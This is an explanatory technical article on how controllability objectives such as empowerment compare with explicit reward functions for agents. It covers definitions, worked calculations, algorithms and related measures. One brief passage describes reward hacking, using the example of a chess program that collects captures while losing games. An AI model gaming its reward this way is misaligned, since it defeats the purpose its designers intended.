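# Controllability-based objectives for agents compared with explicit reward functions

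## What reward functions and controllability objectives are

An artificial agent, such as a program that plays a board game or steers a robot, chooses its actions by some measure of how good the results are. Its designer usually writes this measure as an explicit reward function, a fixed rule that gives a number for each state or action, based for example on points scored or whether a game was won. A controllability objective instead depends on how far the agent's actions can determine future states, without specifying a goal. An agent that maximises it therefore moves towards situations where its actions make a difference. The best-known example is empowerment, which three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed in 2005.

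A reward function and a controllability objective may lead to the same moves for much of a game, since a player with many options is often also winning. They lead to different moves when reaching a goal means giving up options. Other agents complicate both objectives, because an opponent can learn to lower an agent's score, and one agent's control over the future can reduce another's. Still, both objectives use the same mathematical description of an agent acting in a world.

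### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act over a series of steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop: the agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. In the simplest case the observation reveals the whole state of the environment, and the model is then a Markov decision process. It consists of

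- a set of states $s$, for instance every possible position of the pieces on a board;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever route the agent took to get there. (When the agent sees only part of the state, as in most card games, the process is "partially observed", and the agent has to act on a summary of what it has seen so far.)

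A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy collects a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and the return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a point of reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today, and an endless stream of one point per step adds up to 10 instead of infinity. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which reward counts. A designer can ignore all reward after a fixed number of steps, say 20, or let the discount gradually reduce the weight of later rewards. Because the world and the policy may involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return. Its expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the value of that state,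 $V_\pi(s)$.

### Several agents at once

A Markov decision process models one decision-maker and treats any others as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found this too narrow and adopted a more general model, the Markov game. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward function $R_i$, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. An agent's return therefore depends on other agents' policies as well as its own.

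In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single reward function is enough: the agent tries to maximise it and the opponent tries to minimise it. It is no longer obvious what "the best policy" means. A Markov decision process always has a policy that no other policy beats from any state. A game often has none, because a policy that crushes one opponent may lose badly to another. Littman adopts the usual answer from game theory, which is to judge every policy by the opponent that makes it look worst, and then take the policy whose worst case is best. The expected reward in that case is the minimax value. For a game with a single simultaneous move, where the agent plays $a$ and the opponent plays $o$, it is

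$$V = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, R(a, o).$$

In rock, paper, scissors, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always plays rock has a worst case of −1, since the opponent can always play paper. An agent that plays each move a third of the time gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does. No policy guarantees more, so the value is 0. In a game with many states, the same formula applies to each state, with $R(a,o)$ replaced by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow.

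The lecture slides *Markov games* present Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem that the order of "max" and "min" makes no difference in these games. A player who commits to a policy first is therefore at no disadvantage, as long as the policy can choose actions at random.

Littman's experiment shows how much the assumption about the opponent matters. He built a soccer game on a four-by-five grid, in which two players each step in one of four directions or stand still, and carrying the ball into the correct goal earns a point. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action without keeping track of the opponent's move, and two with a minimax version of the same method. Against an opponent that moved at random, all four won more than 99 per cent of their completed games. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax policies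 won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of games against their challengers, short of the 50 per cent that a fully trained minimax policy should reach. The Q-learning policies won none, because Q-learning produces a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

All four policies had the same reward for the same goals. They differed in their opponent model, which is the assumption in the calculation about how other agents will act. A controllability objective also needs an opponent model whenever another agent can change the state.

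### Who chooses the reward

Littman chose to make a goal in that soccer game worth one point. Most game-playing rewards are either a running score or a final result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end). Even when the rules of a game determine who has won, the designer still decides what to reward, when to reward it and how steeply to discount future rewards.

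Small differences in a reward function change an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent gets 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. It then gets the same total reward whether it walks straight out or wanders for a thousand steps first. If it loses a point for every step instead, it gets more reward by leaving sooner. A chess program rewarded for captures as well as wins may learn to collect pieces while losing games. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

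Researchers often divide rewards into extrinsic and intrinsic. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes extrinsic rewards as coming from outside the agent and relating directly to the task, while intrinsic rewards encourage generally useful behaviour such as exploration. It traces the idea of intrinsic rewards to Harlow's observation in 1950 that monkeys will work at puzzles without any external reward. It also describes a common way to combine the two types, as a weighted sum balanced by a coefficient between 0 and 1. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is intrinsic if it can be computed from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

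The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards does not match the one between explicit reward functions and controllability objectives. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with training language models, classes the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic and the reward for putting the answer in the right format as intrinsic. The formatting reward is still an explicit reward function, because a rule that someone wrote determines its value. Some intrinsic rewards are also not about control. Belikov's review covers curiosity and learning progress alongside empowerment, and an agent can learn a great deal about something it cannot change.

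### Where the idea of maximising control came from

Heinz von Foerster was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of systems in which sensing and acting feed into each other. He ended an early paper with what he called the ethical imperative, "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, addressed to family therapists, von Foerster (1991) connected this maxim to responsibility. He argued that people who say they had no choice are usually passing the blame to somebody else, and that the freedom to choose brings responsibility for the choice. The maxim is advice to human beings. It comes with no method for counting choices and doesn't specify whether the actor should increase their own choices or everybody's.

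*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the problem that most utility functions are built for one system and one task, so designers have to start again with each new task. The paper uses "utility function" to mean a function that specifies which situations a system should prefer. Living things partly avoid the problem through homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature and sugar level within bounds. The mechanism is general, but evolution has had to determine which quantities to regulate separately for different groups of organisms. Klyubin and colleagues hypothesised that a single utility function might serve all species, one that an agent could evaluate locally, without global knowledge of the world or an unlimited record of its past.

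Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, looks for what three specific utilities have in common: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Having more of any of them gives the organism more options. Othello players had similarly begun to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player, because the player with more moves is better off on average. These examples motivate the hypothesis but don't establish it. Sugar also keeps the bacterium alive, so it is hard to tell from the example alone whether sugar is valuable for the options it provides or as food.

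Klyubin and colleagues point out that counting an agent's available actions does not measure its control, because different actions may lead to the same result, and the same action may lead to different results on different occasions. An agent with a hundred buttons that all do nothing has no control. Whether two results count as different also depends on what is observed. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one also feels one's hands. Klyubin and colleagues therefore count only differences that reach the agent's own sensor, meaning the part of the future state used to measure its control, and they use units from information theory.

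### Actions as messages

Information theory begins with uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity $Y$ measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

With the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result. Conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average once one knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

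$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons with equal probability, and a lamp then glows red or green. If the left button always gives red and the right always gives green, the button and the colour share 1 bit. If the colour doesn't depend on the button, they share 0 bits. If the lamp shows the button's assigned colour nine times in ten and the other colour otherwise, knowing the button leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour, so they share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

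Claude Shannon developed these quantities to study communication, where a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. Klyubin and colleagues apply the same picture to an agent and its future. The signal sent is the sequence of actions the agent takes over the next $n$ steps, and the signal received is the state of its sensor afterward. The channel is everything in between, including the agent's body and the rest of the world, and the probabilities $p(s_{t+n} \mid a_t, \dots, a_{t+n-1})$ describe it completely. A slippery floor adds noise to the channel. A wall makes two different action sequences lead to the same sensor state, since an agent that pushes against it ends up in the same place as if it had stood still. The more reliably the actions could be inferred from the later sensor state, the more control the agent has.

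Mutual information is symmetric, so it registers any statistical link between actions and states, whether or not the actions caused the states. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its action shares a good deal of information with its current state, but only because the room determined the action. The remedy is to hold the current state fixed and measure what difference the actions make from there. Mutual information also depends on how often the agent uses each action. An agent that presses only the left button transmits no information, even if its buttons would control the lamp perfectly. Empowerment therefore uses the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could achieve.

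This calculation uses no goal or external reward, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call the measure task-independent in *Empowerment – An Introduction*. The way the agent's body and sensors fit into the world determines its value. But a designer still decides which actions make up the message, what the sensor registers and how many steps separate the actions and the sensor reading.

### An agent at a fork

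Klyubin and colleagues sum up their proposal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The small example below compares the two kinds of objective in a case where everything else is not equal.

An agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to a goal tile, which gives 1 point and ends the game. Going right takes it to the centre of an empty three-by-three-tile room, and the door locks behind it. At each step in the room, the agent has five actions: move one tile up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A move into a wall leaves it in place. Nothing in the room gives points, every move works reliably, and the agent's sensor reports exactly which tile it is on.

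The goal tile is a terminal state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that any action taken from a terminal state results in the same state. If the agent keeps choosing among its five actions after the game has ended, it stays on the goal tile and earns no further reward.

Which way does the agent go if it maximises its return, and which way if it maximises its control over where it will be?

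## How empowerment is defined and calculated

An agent that maximises its return goes left at the fork, because the goal tile gives 1 point and the room gives none. Predicting where an agent that maximises control would go requires the exact definition of empowerment.

### The definition

Let the agent be in state $s$. Write $A^n$ for its next $n$ actions taken together, and $S_n$ for what its sensor registers after the last of them. The $n$-step empowerment of $s$ is the channel capacity from those actions to that sensor reading:

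$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s).$$

Only $p(a^n)$, the probability of choosing each sequence, varies in the calculation. The world's response, $p(s_n \mid a^n, s)$, stays fixed.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets this mutual information, $H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A^n, s)$, as a combination of variety and controllability. The first term is large when many different outcomes can occur, and the second is small when the agent's choice determines which one occurs.

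The definition also assumes that the agent knows its present state. Suppose two buttons turn a lamp red or green, and a hidden switch swaps the two colours. An agent that knows the position of the switch controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the agent doesn't know the position, and both positions are equally likely, then each button gives red half the time and the agent has 0 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani generalize this in their survey *Empowerment*, where they state that an agent has higher average empowerment the better it can tell apart the states that change the effect of its actions.

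### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. $H(S_n \mid A^n, s)$ is then zero, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the outcome. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by picking one sequence for each reachable outcome and giving those sequences equal probability. Therefore

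$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|,$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the set of distinct sensor readings that the agent can produce in $n$ steps.

In the fork example, all five actions on the goal tile have the same outcome, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits at any horizon. From the centre of the room, the five actions lead to five different tiles, which gives $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but these end on only nine different tiles, which gives $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. A longer horizon does not increase this value, because the room has only nine tiles.

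| Where the agent is | Points on arrival | 1-step empowerment | 2-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tile | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Centre of the room | 0 | 2.32 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Tile at the middle of a wall | 0 | 2.00 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Corner of the room | 0 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment therefore goes right and gives up the only point in the game. (Mobility would not separate the two places, since the agent has five actions in both.)

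Suppose that every action in the room, including staying still, lands the agent on one of the nine tiles at random. The outcomes are as varied as before, with an entropy of 3.17 bits. But knowing the action no longer helps to predict the tile, so the conditional entropy is also 3.17 bits. The difference is 0, so the room has no more empowerment than the goal tile.

Klyubin and colleagues first mapped empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze with the same five actions. The survey *Empowerment* reproduces their map for a horizon of five steps. Values range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the most cramped position and 46 from the best one, compared with 61 in an open field. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps. This link can't hold in every world, because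 a door six steps away doesn't affect a five-step calculation.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting no longer works when the same actions can have different outcomes, and equal probabilities may no longer be the best choice. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It searches for the best $p(a)$, where $a$ is a whole sequence of actions and $s'$ is the final sensor reading:

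1. Give every sequence a starting probability above zero, for instance the same one.
2. Work out the overall probability of each reading, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s' \mid a)$.
3. For each sequence, measure how far its own outcomes differ from that overall pattern:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}.$$

4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
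5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$ changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

The quantity $d(a)$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each pass shifts probability from sequences with common outcomes to those with distinctive ones. A sequence that starts with zero probability would stay at zero, so step 1 requires every starting probability to be above zero.

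For example, suppose a lamp has two buttons. The left button always gives red, and the right button gives green half the time and red otherwise. If each button starts with a probability of 0.5, the lamp glows red 75 per cent of the time. The left button then has a divergence of 0.415 bits and the right button 0.208, so the first estimate of the capacity is their average, 0.311 bits. One update moves the probabilities to 0.536 for the left button and 0.464 for the right, and the estimate rises to 0.317. With further updates, the probabilities settle at 0.6 and 0.4, where both divergences equal the capacity, 0.322 bits.

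The two divergences end up equal for a general reason. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that empowerment is a kind of radius. Each way of acting gives a probability distribution over future states. If Kullback–Leibler divergence serves as the distance, then empowerment is the distance from the best central point $q$ to the furthest distribution $p$ that the agent can bring about:

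$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_{q} \max_{p} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Every behaviour the optimal solution uses lies at this maximum distance from the centre. The formula also provides a check on the algorithm, because the capacity lies between the average and the largest value of $d(a)$ at every pass. In the lamp example, these bounds are 0.311 and 0.415 bits after the first pass. Ji and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a grid in which a key gives access to extra areas. An agent that maximised empowerment fetched the key first and then went to the middle of the grid.

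Two features make empowerment easier to calculate. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the maximisation is a concave problem, so the algorithm cannot get stuck on a peak lower than the highest one. The paper also points out that a program can calculate the empowerment of one state without knowing that of any other. In reinforcement learning, a program has to work out the values of states together, because the value of each state depends on the values of those that follow it.

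Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons because there are so many action sequences. Five actions give 3,125 sequences at a horizon of five steps, nearly 10 million at ten steps and about 95 trillion at twenty. Every pass of the algorithm goes through each combination of sequence and reading, so computation time grows exponentially with $n$. In a deterministic world, a program can avoid much of this work by keeping a list of the distinct states reached so far and extending it one step at a time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, estimated empowerment in a deterministic block world by sparse sampling, which tries only some of the sequences. This was much faster, but it made the agent's decisions partly random.

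Anthony and colleagues found another shortcut in 2011, which the survey *Empowerment* describes. Their program examines every short action sequence from a state, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats the process from the states where those sequences end. Adding a little noise improves the selection because it makes neighbouring tiles harder to tell apart, so the program favours sequences with very different results. Without noise, two sequences that end on neighbouring tiles count for as much as two that end far apart.

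### Scoring a state and choosing an action

The distribution $p(a^n)$ that achieves the capacity is used only to score a state, and the agent does not act on it. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, distinguish the probing sequences used in the calculation, which the agent never carries out as such, from the action it then takes.

At the centre of the three-by-three room, the best probing distribution gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth. The agent uses this distribution to calculate empowerment, not to choose its actions. If it maximises one-step empowerment, it compares the tiles it could be on next and stays at the centre, which has 2.32 bits of empowerment, while each neighbouring tile has 2.00 bits.

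The usual rule is to take the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathfrak{E}_n(s').$$

This rule is greedy because it uses only the next state's score. An agent can instead treat $\mathfrak{E}_n(s)$ as the reward for being in state $s$ and maximise the discounted sum, as Ji and colleagues do. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) takes the same approach and mentions Q-learning as one way to find the policy. The two rules can produce different behaviour. If a narrow corridor separates a small room from a large hall, a greedy agent may stay in the room because the first step into the corridor lowers its empowerment. An agent that gives enough weight to later rewards will walk through the corridor to the hall.

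When empowerment replaces the reward, the rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm works as before. But each state's score is now calculated from the transition probabilities, so the agent needs a model of them, at least for nearby states. Errors in the model cause errors in the score. If the agent has learned little about some part of the world, its predictions there are uncertain, and the calculation treats this uncertainty as real noise. Unfamiliar states may then appear to offer less control than they do.

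### Effective empowerment

Mutual information can also measure the control that an agent exercises under the policy $\pi$ it follows. This is its effective empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I_\pi(A^n; S_n \mid s).$$

The formula contains no maximisation. Belikov calls the one-step version "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it cannot exceed empowerment, which depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions but not on the policy. Philippe Capdepuy drew the same distinction in a 2011 thesis, calling the on-policy quantity "actualized" empowerment. Ji and colleagues use "effective" for the on-policy quantity and "potential" for the channel capacity.

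An agent at the centre of the room that always stays still has an effective one-step empowerment of 0 bits, because its action is certain and carries no information. If it stays half the time and otherwise picks one of the four moves with equal probability, it has 2 bits. It reaches the maximum of 2.32 bits only if it uses all five actions equally often.

Maximising effective empowerment produces different behaviour from maximising empowerment. Ji and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on a simulated hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The policy that maximised empowerment climbed to the top, from which it could reach many places. The policy that maximised effective empowerment learned a set of distinct routes down.

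Researchers often choose effective empowerment because it is easier to calculate. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it as a tractable alternative to the original objective. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) likewise takes the policies of a person and an assistant as given, and measures how much the distribution over future states changes with the person's action. The drawback is that a low value can mean either that a person has few options or that they don't use the options they have. Someone who sits still in an unlocked room has the same effective empowerment over their location as someone who sits still in a locked one, although the first person has much more empowerment.

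### Plans that react to events

All the sequences so far have been open-loop, meaning that the agent picks every action at the start and carries them out whatever happens. In a deterministic world, this doesn't reduce the agent's control, because it can predict each intermediate state. With noise, an open-loop calculation can underestimate the agent's control, since a real agent would notice a disturbance and correct for it. Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on sensor readings taken during the sequence.

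Tiomkin, Salge and Polani built a small world, the Windy Bridge, to show the difference between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment. A bridge three steps long connects a narrow corridor on the left to a wide open space on the right. There is water on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in can do nothing more. At each step, the wind may push the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge, because many action sequences chosen in advance ended in the water, and rose again only past the halfway point, so an agent that followed it greedily would have stayed in the corridor. Closed-loop empowerment rose steadily from left to right. The two measures were equal without wind, and the gap widened as the wind grew stronger.

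The survey *Empowerment* predicted that closed-loop calculations would make little difference in most scenarios. Tiomkin and colleagues designed the Windy Bridge to show the difference, so their result shows that it can be large but not how often this happens. They suggest that open-loop calculations can also underestimate an agent's control when its surroundings respond to its actions, as an opponent does in most games.

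Their version, process empowerment, is

$$\max_{\pi}\, I(S_n;\; S_1, \dots, S_{n-1}, A^n \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ may react to everything the agent has sensed and done since the start. They solve it with a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that updates the policy for each time step in turn. But the formula includes the intermediate sensor readings as well as the actions. As Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore also counts the influence of chance events. Imagine a lamp that picks red or green at random after one step and then keeps that colour. The reading after one step predicts the reading after two, so the formula gives 1 bit, even if the agent's buttons aren't connected to anything.

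Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the agent's choice of skill, where a skill is a complete policy that can react to events. The agent picks a label $z$ at the start, and each label stands for a skill. They compute the mutual information between $z$ and the future state. The disconnected buttons score 0 bits because no choice of skill affects the lamp. They take the future state at a random time, whose average depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, instead of after a fixed number of steps.

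### Continuous systems and water-filling

A robot's positions and forces are real numbers, so a program cannot list them all. The definition of empowerment still applies, but without noise its value is usually infinite, because the force of a single push could encode a number with endless decimal places and a perfect sensor would read every digit.

Rounding continuous values makes the problem finite but can make an agent's control appear to differ between states where it is the same. Suppose a robot can move 0.2 units left or right along a line, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the robot can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The robot therefore appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

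More commonly, researchers replace the real system with a simpler one whose capacity has a known solution. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in four steps, then extends it to agents whose actions interfere with each other.

1. Treat the actions as small pushes away from the path that the system would follow by itself, and keep only their linear effect. A matrix $F$ then converts a sequence of actions into a change in the future state.
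2. Assume that the probing actions follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with a limit $P$ on their total variance. This limit is the power budget.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the sensor, which keeps the capacity finite.
4. Divide the power among the directions in which the agent can move the system, by a procedure known as water-filling.

With a sensor that covers the whole state and has independent noise of variance 1 in every direction, the result is

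$$\mathfrak{E}(s) \approx \max_{\Sigma:\, \operatorname{tr}\Sigma \le P} \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \det\!\left(I + F \Sigma F^{\top}\right),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the actions and $I$ is the identity matrix. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this into separate channels that don't affect each other. Each channel has a squared gain $g_i$, which measures how strongly a push in that direction shows up in the future state. The problem becomes

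$$\max_{P_1, P_2, \dots} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 + g_i P_i), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P, \quad P_i \ge 0.$$

(The survey *Empowerment* prints the gain itself in this formula, but the determinant above requires its square.)

Each extra unit of power in a channel adds less than the one before. The best plan is therefore to put power into the strongest channel until the next strongest would give an equal return, and then to share further power between them. Channel $i$ gets $P_i = \max(0,\, \mu - 1/g_i)$, with $\mu$ chosen so that the powers add up to $P$. This is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor has height $1/g_i$ at channel $i$, the water rises to the level $\mu$, and the depth at each channel is the power it gets.

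Take two channels with squared gains of 4 and 1, and a power budget of 2. The floors are at heights 0.25 and 1. If both channels get power, then $(\mu - 0.25) + (\mu - 1) = 2$, so $\mu = 1.625$. The strong channel gets 1.375 and the weak one gets 0.625. The capacity is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 4 \times 1.375) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 0.625) \approx 1.35 + 0.35 = 1.70 \text{ bits}.$$

Splitting the budget equally between the channels would give 1.66 bits, and putting all of it into the strong channel would give 1.58 bits. With a budget of 0.75 or less, the best allocation would give the weak channel nothing.

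The power budget can change which of two states has more empowerment. For example, one state may have two channels with squared gains of 4 and 1, while another has two channels with squared gains of 2.5 each. At a power of 0.5, the first state has more empowerment, with 0.79 bits compared with 0.70. At a power of 2, the second has more, with 1.81 bits compared with 1.70. The survey *Empowerment* reports the same kind of reversal for a simulated pendulum. A weak motor swung the pendulum up and balanced it at the top, where small pushes have large effects. With more power, the pendulum could stay at the bottom, because a strong motor could reach the relevant positions from there.

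Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, used the linear method on a pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre of torque. At each moment, their controller chose the torque that led to the highest empowerment over a horizon of half a second. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, brought it upright and kept it there with very small corrections, although it had no reward for being upright. The controller had the pendulum's equations of motion, so the experiment tested the objective and not learning.

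The method is fast because most of the computation is a single matrix decomposition. Its weakness is that it assumes a linear response, which smooths out sudden gains in control, such as when an agent touches a box and can start pushing it. A limit on total variance also describes most motors poorly, because they have hard upper and lower limits. Tiomkin and colleagues note that no efficient method is known for arbitrary systems. For large ones, researchers use neural networks to estimate the mutual information from data.

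### Controllability in control theory

Engineers had a concept of controllability long before empowerment. Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960, for linear systems of the form

$$x_{k+1} = M x_k + B u_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the input, and the matrices $M$ and $B$ describe how the state develops and how the input affects it. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. One test uses the controllability Gramian, which adds up the effects of inputs at each of the last $n$ steps:

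$$W_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} M^k B B^{\top} (M^{\top})^k.$$

The system is controllable if this matrix has full rank for a large enough $n$, meaning all its eigenvalues are above zero. If an eigenvalue is zero, no input can move the state in the corresponding direction.

The same matrix appears in the calculation of empowerment. For a linear system, $W_n = F F^{\top}$, so its eigenvalues are the squared gains in the water-filling problem above. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) worked out the connection for continuous-time systems, where an integral replaces the sum.

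The result of Kalman's test depends only on whether any eigenvalue of the Gramian is zero, while empowerment depends on how large the eigenvalues are relative to the noise and the available power. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.0001, and the power is 2. The system passes Kalman's test, because unlimited inputs could take it anywhere. But water-filling puts all the power into the strong direction, and the capacity is 1.58 bits. The capacity would be the same if the weak eigenvalue were 0 and the system failed the test. A system that fails can even have a higher capacity than one that passes. At the same power, eigenvalues of 100 and 0 give 3.83 bits, while eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give 1.70 bits. Empowerment can also be calculated where the Gramian doesn't apply, such as in board games, because the calculation requires only probabilities, not a linear system.

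The Gramian also shows how empowerment changes as the horizon grows. With a fixed total power and a perfect sensor, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby found that capacity levels off at a finite value. The effects of early inputs die away in a stable system, so only recent inputs matter. In an unstable system those effects grow, but so do the effects of random disturbances. When the sensor noise also increased with the length of the horizon, capacity rose from zero and then declined, so control was greatest at a particular horizon determined by the system's dynamics.

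## Other measures of control over the future

Several other measures give high values to states from which an agent can do many things. They often rank states in the same order as empowerment, but they differ in how they treat chance, the route to an outcome, and the loss of old options. The goal tile and the three-by-three room from the fork example show most of these differences.

### Mobility

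Mobility is the number of moves open to an agent or, over a longer horizon, the number of different states it can reach in $n$ steps. In a deterministic world where the sensor reports the whole state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so the two measures rank states identically. Their rankings can differ when the agent doesn't know for certain what its actions will do.

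Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested such a case in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*. A player starts on top of a wall between two rooms. If it moves east or west, it drops into the room on that side and can't climb back. If it tries to move north or south, it stays where it is. Two programs each chose a sequence of two moves. One maximised soft-horizon empowerment, a version of empowerment that also estimates how much control the player will have during some further steps (here two). The other, greedy mobility, estimated how many states the player could reach in the two steps after each sequence and chose the sequence with the highest number, breaking ties at random.

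In a second version of the test, each run had a 50 per cent chance of having all directions in the eastern room rotated: north took the player south, south took it east, east took it west, and west took it north. The programs could not tell in advance which runs would be affected. Each program ran 1,000 times in each version.

| Program and eastern room | Went east | Stayed on the wall | Went west |
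|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, normal directions | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Empowerment, rotated in half of runs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mobility, normal directions | 32.4% | 34.2% | 33.4% |
| Mobility, rotated in half of runs | 25.5% | 35.5% | 39.0% |

Anthony and colleagues conclude that the rotation did not significantly change the moves that greedy mobility selected. However, the share of moves to the east fell by about seven percentage points, more than chance would usually produce in 1,000 runs. Greedy mobility still sent the player into the unpredictable room a quarter of the time.

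For a single step on open floor, four reliable moves lead to four different tiles, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the directions may be rotated, each move has two equally likely results. The player can still reach four tiles, so its mobility is unchanged, but knowing the move now leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the tile, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. Over several steps, a closed-loop calculation would show a smaller loss, because the player would learn from its first move whether the directions were rotated.

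### Causal entropy

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a measure based on whole paths through the future. The causal entropy of a state $s$ is the entropy of the path that the system will take over the next $\tau$ steps:

$$S_c(s, \tau) = -\sum_{x} p(x \mid s) \log_2 p(x \mid s),$$

where $x$ runs over all paths of that length from $s$. A causal entropic force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes a version that gives all available paths the same probability. Causal entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, and the system moves to each new state with a probability proportional to the number of paths that state makes available.

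The agent can take 21 two-step paths from the centre of the three-by-three room, which gives a causal entropy of 4.39 bits. These paths end on only nine tiles, so two-step empowerment is lower, at 3.17 bits. If every action instead lands the agent on a random tile, there are 81 equally likely paths, and causal entropy rises to 6.34 bits while empowerment is 0. Causal entropy includes all the variety in the agent's possible paths, whether or not its actions produce it.

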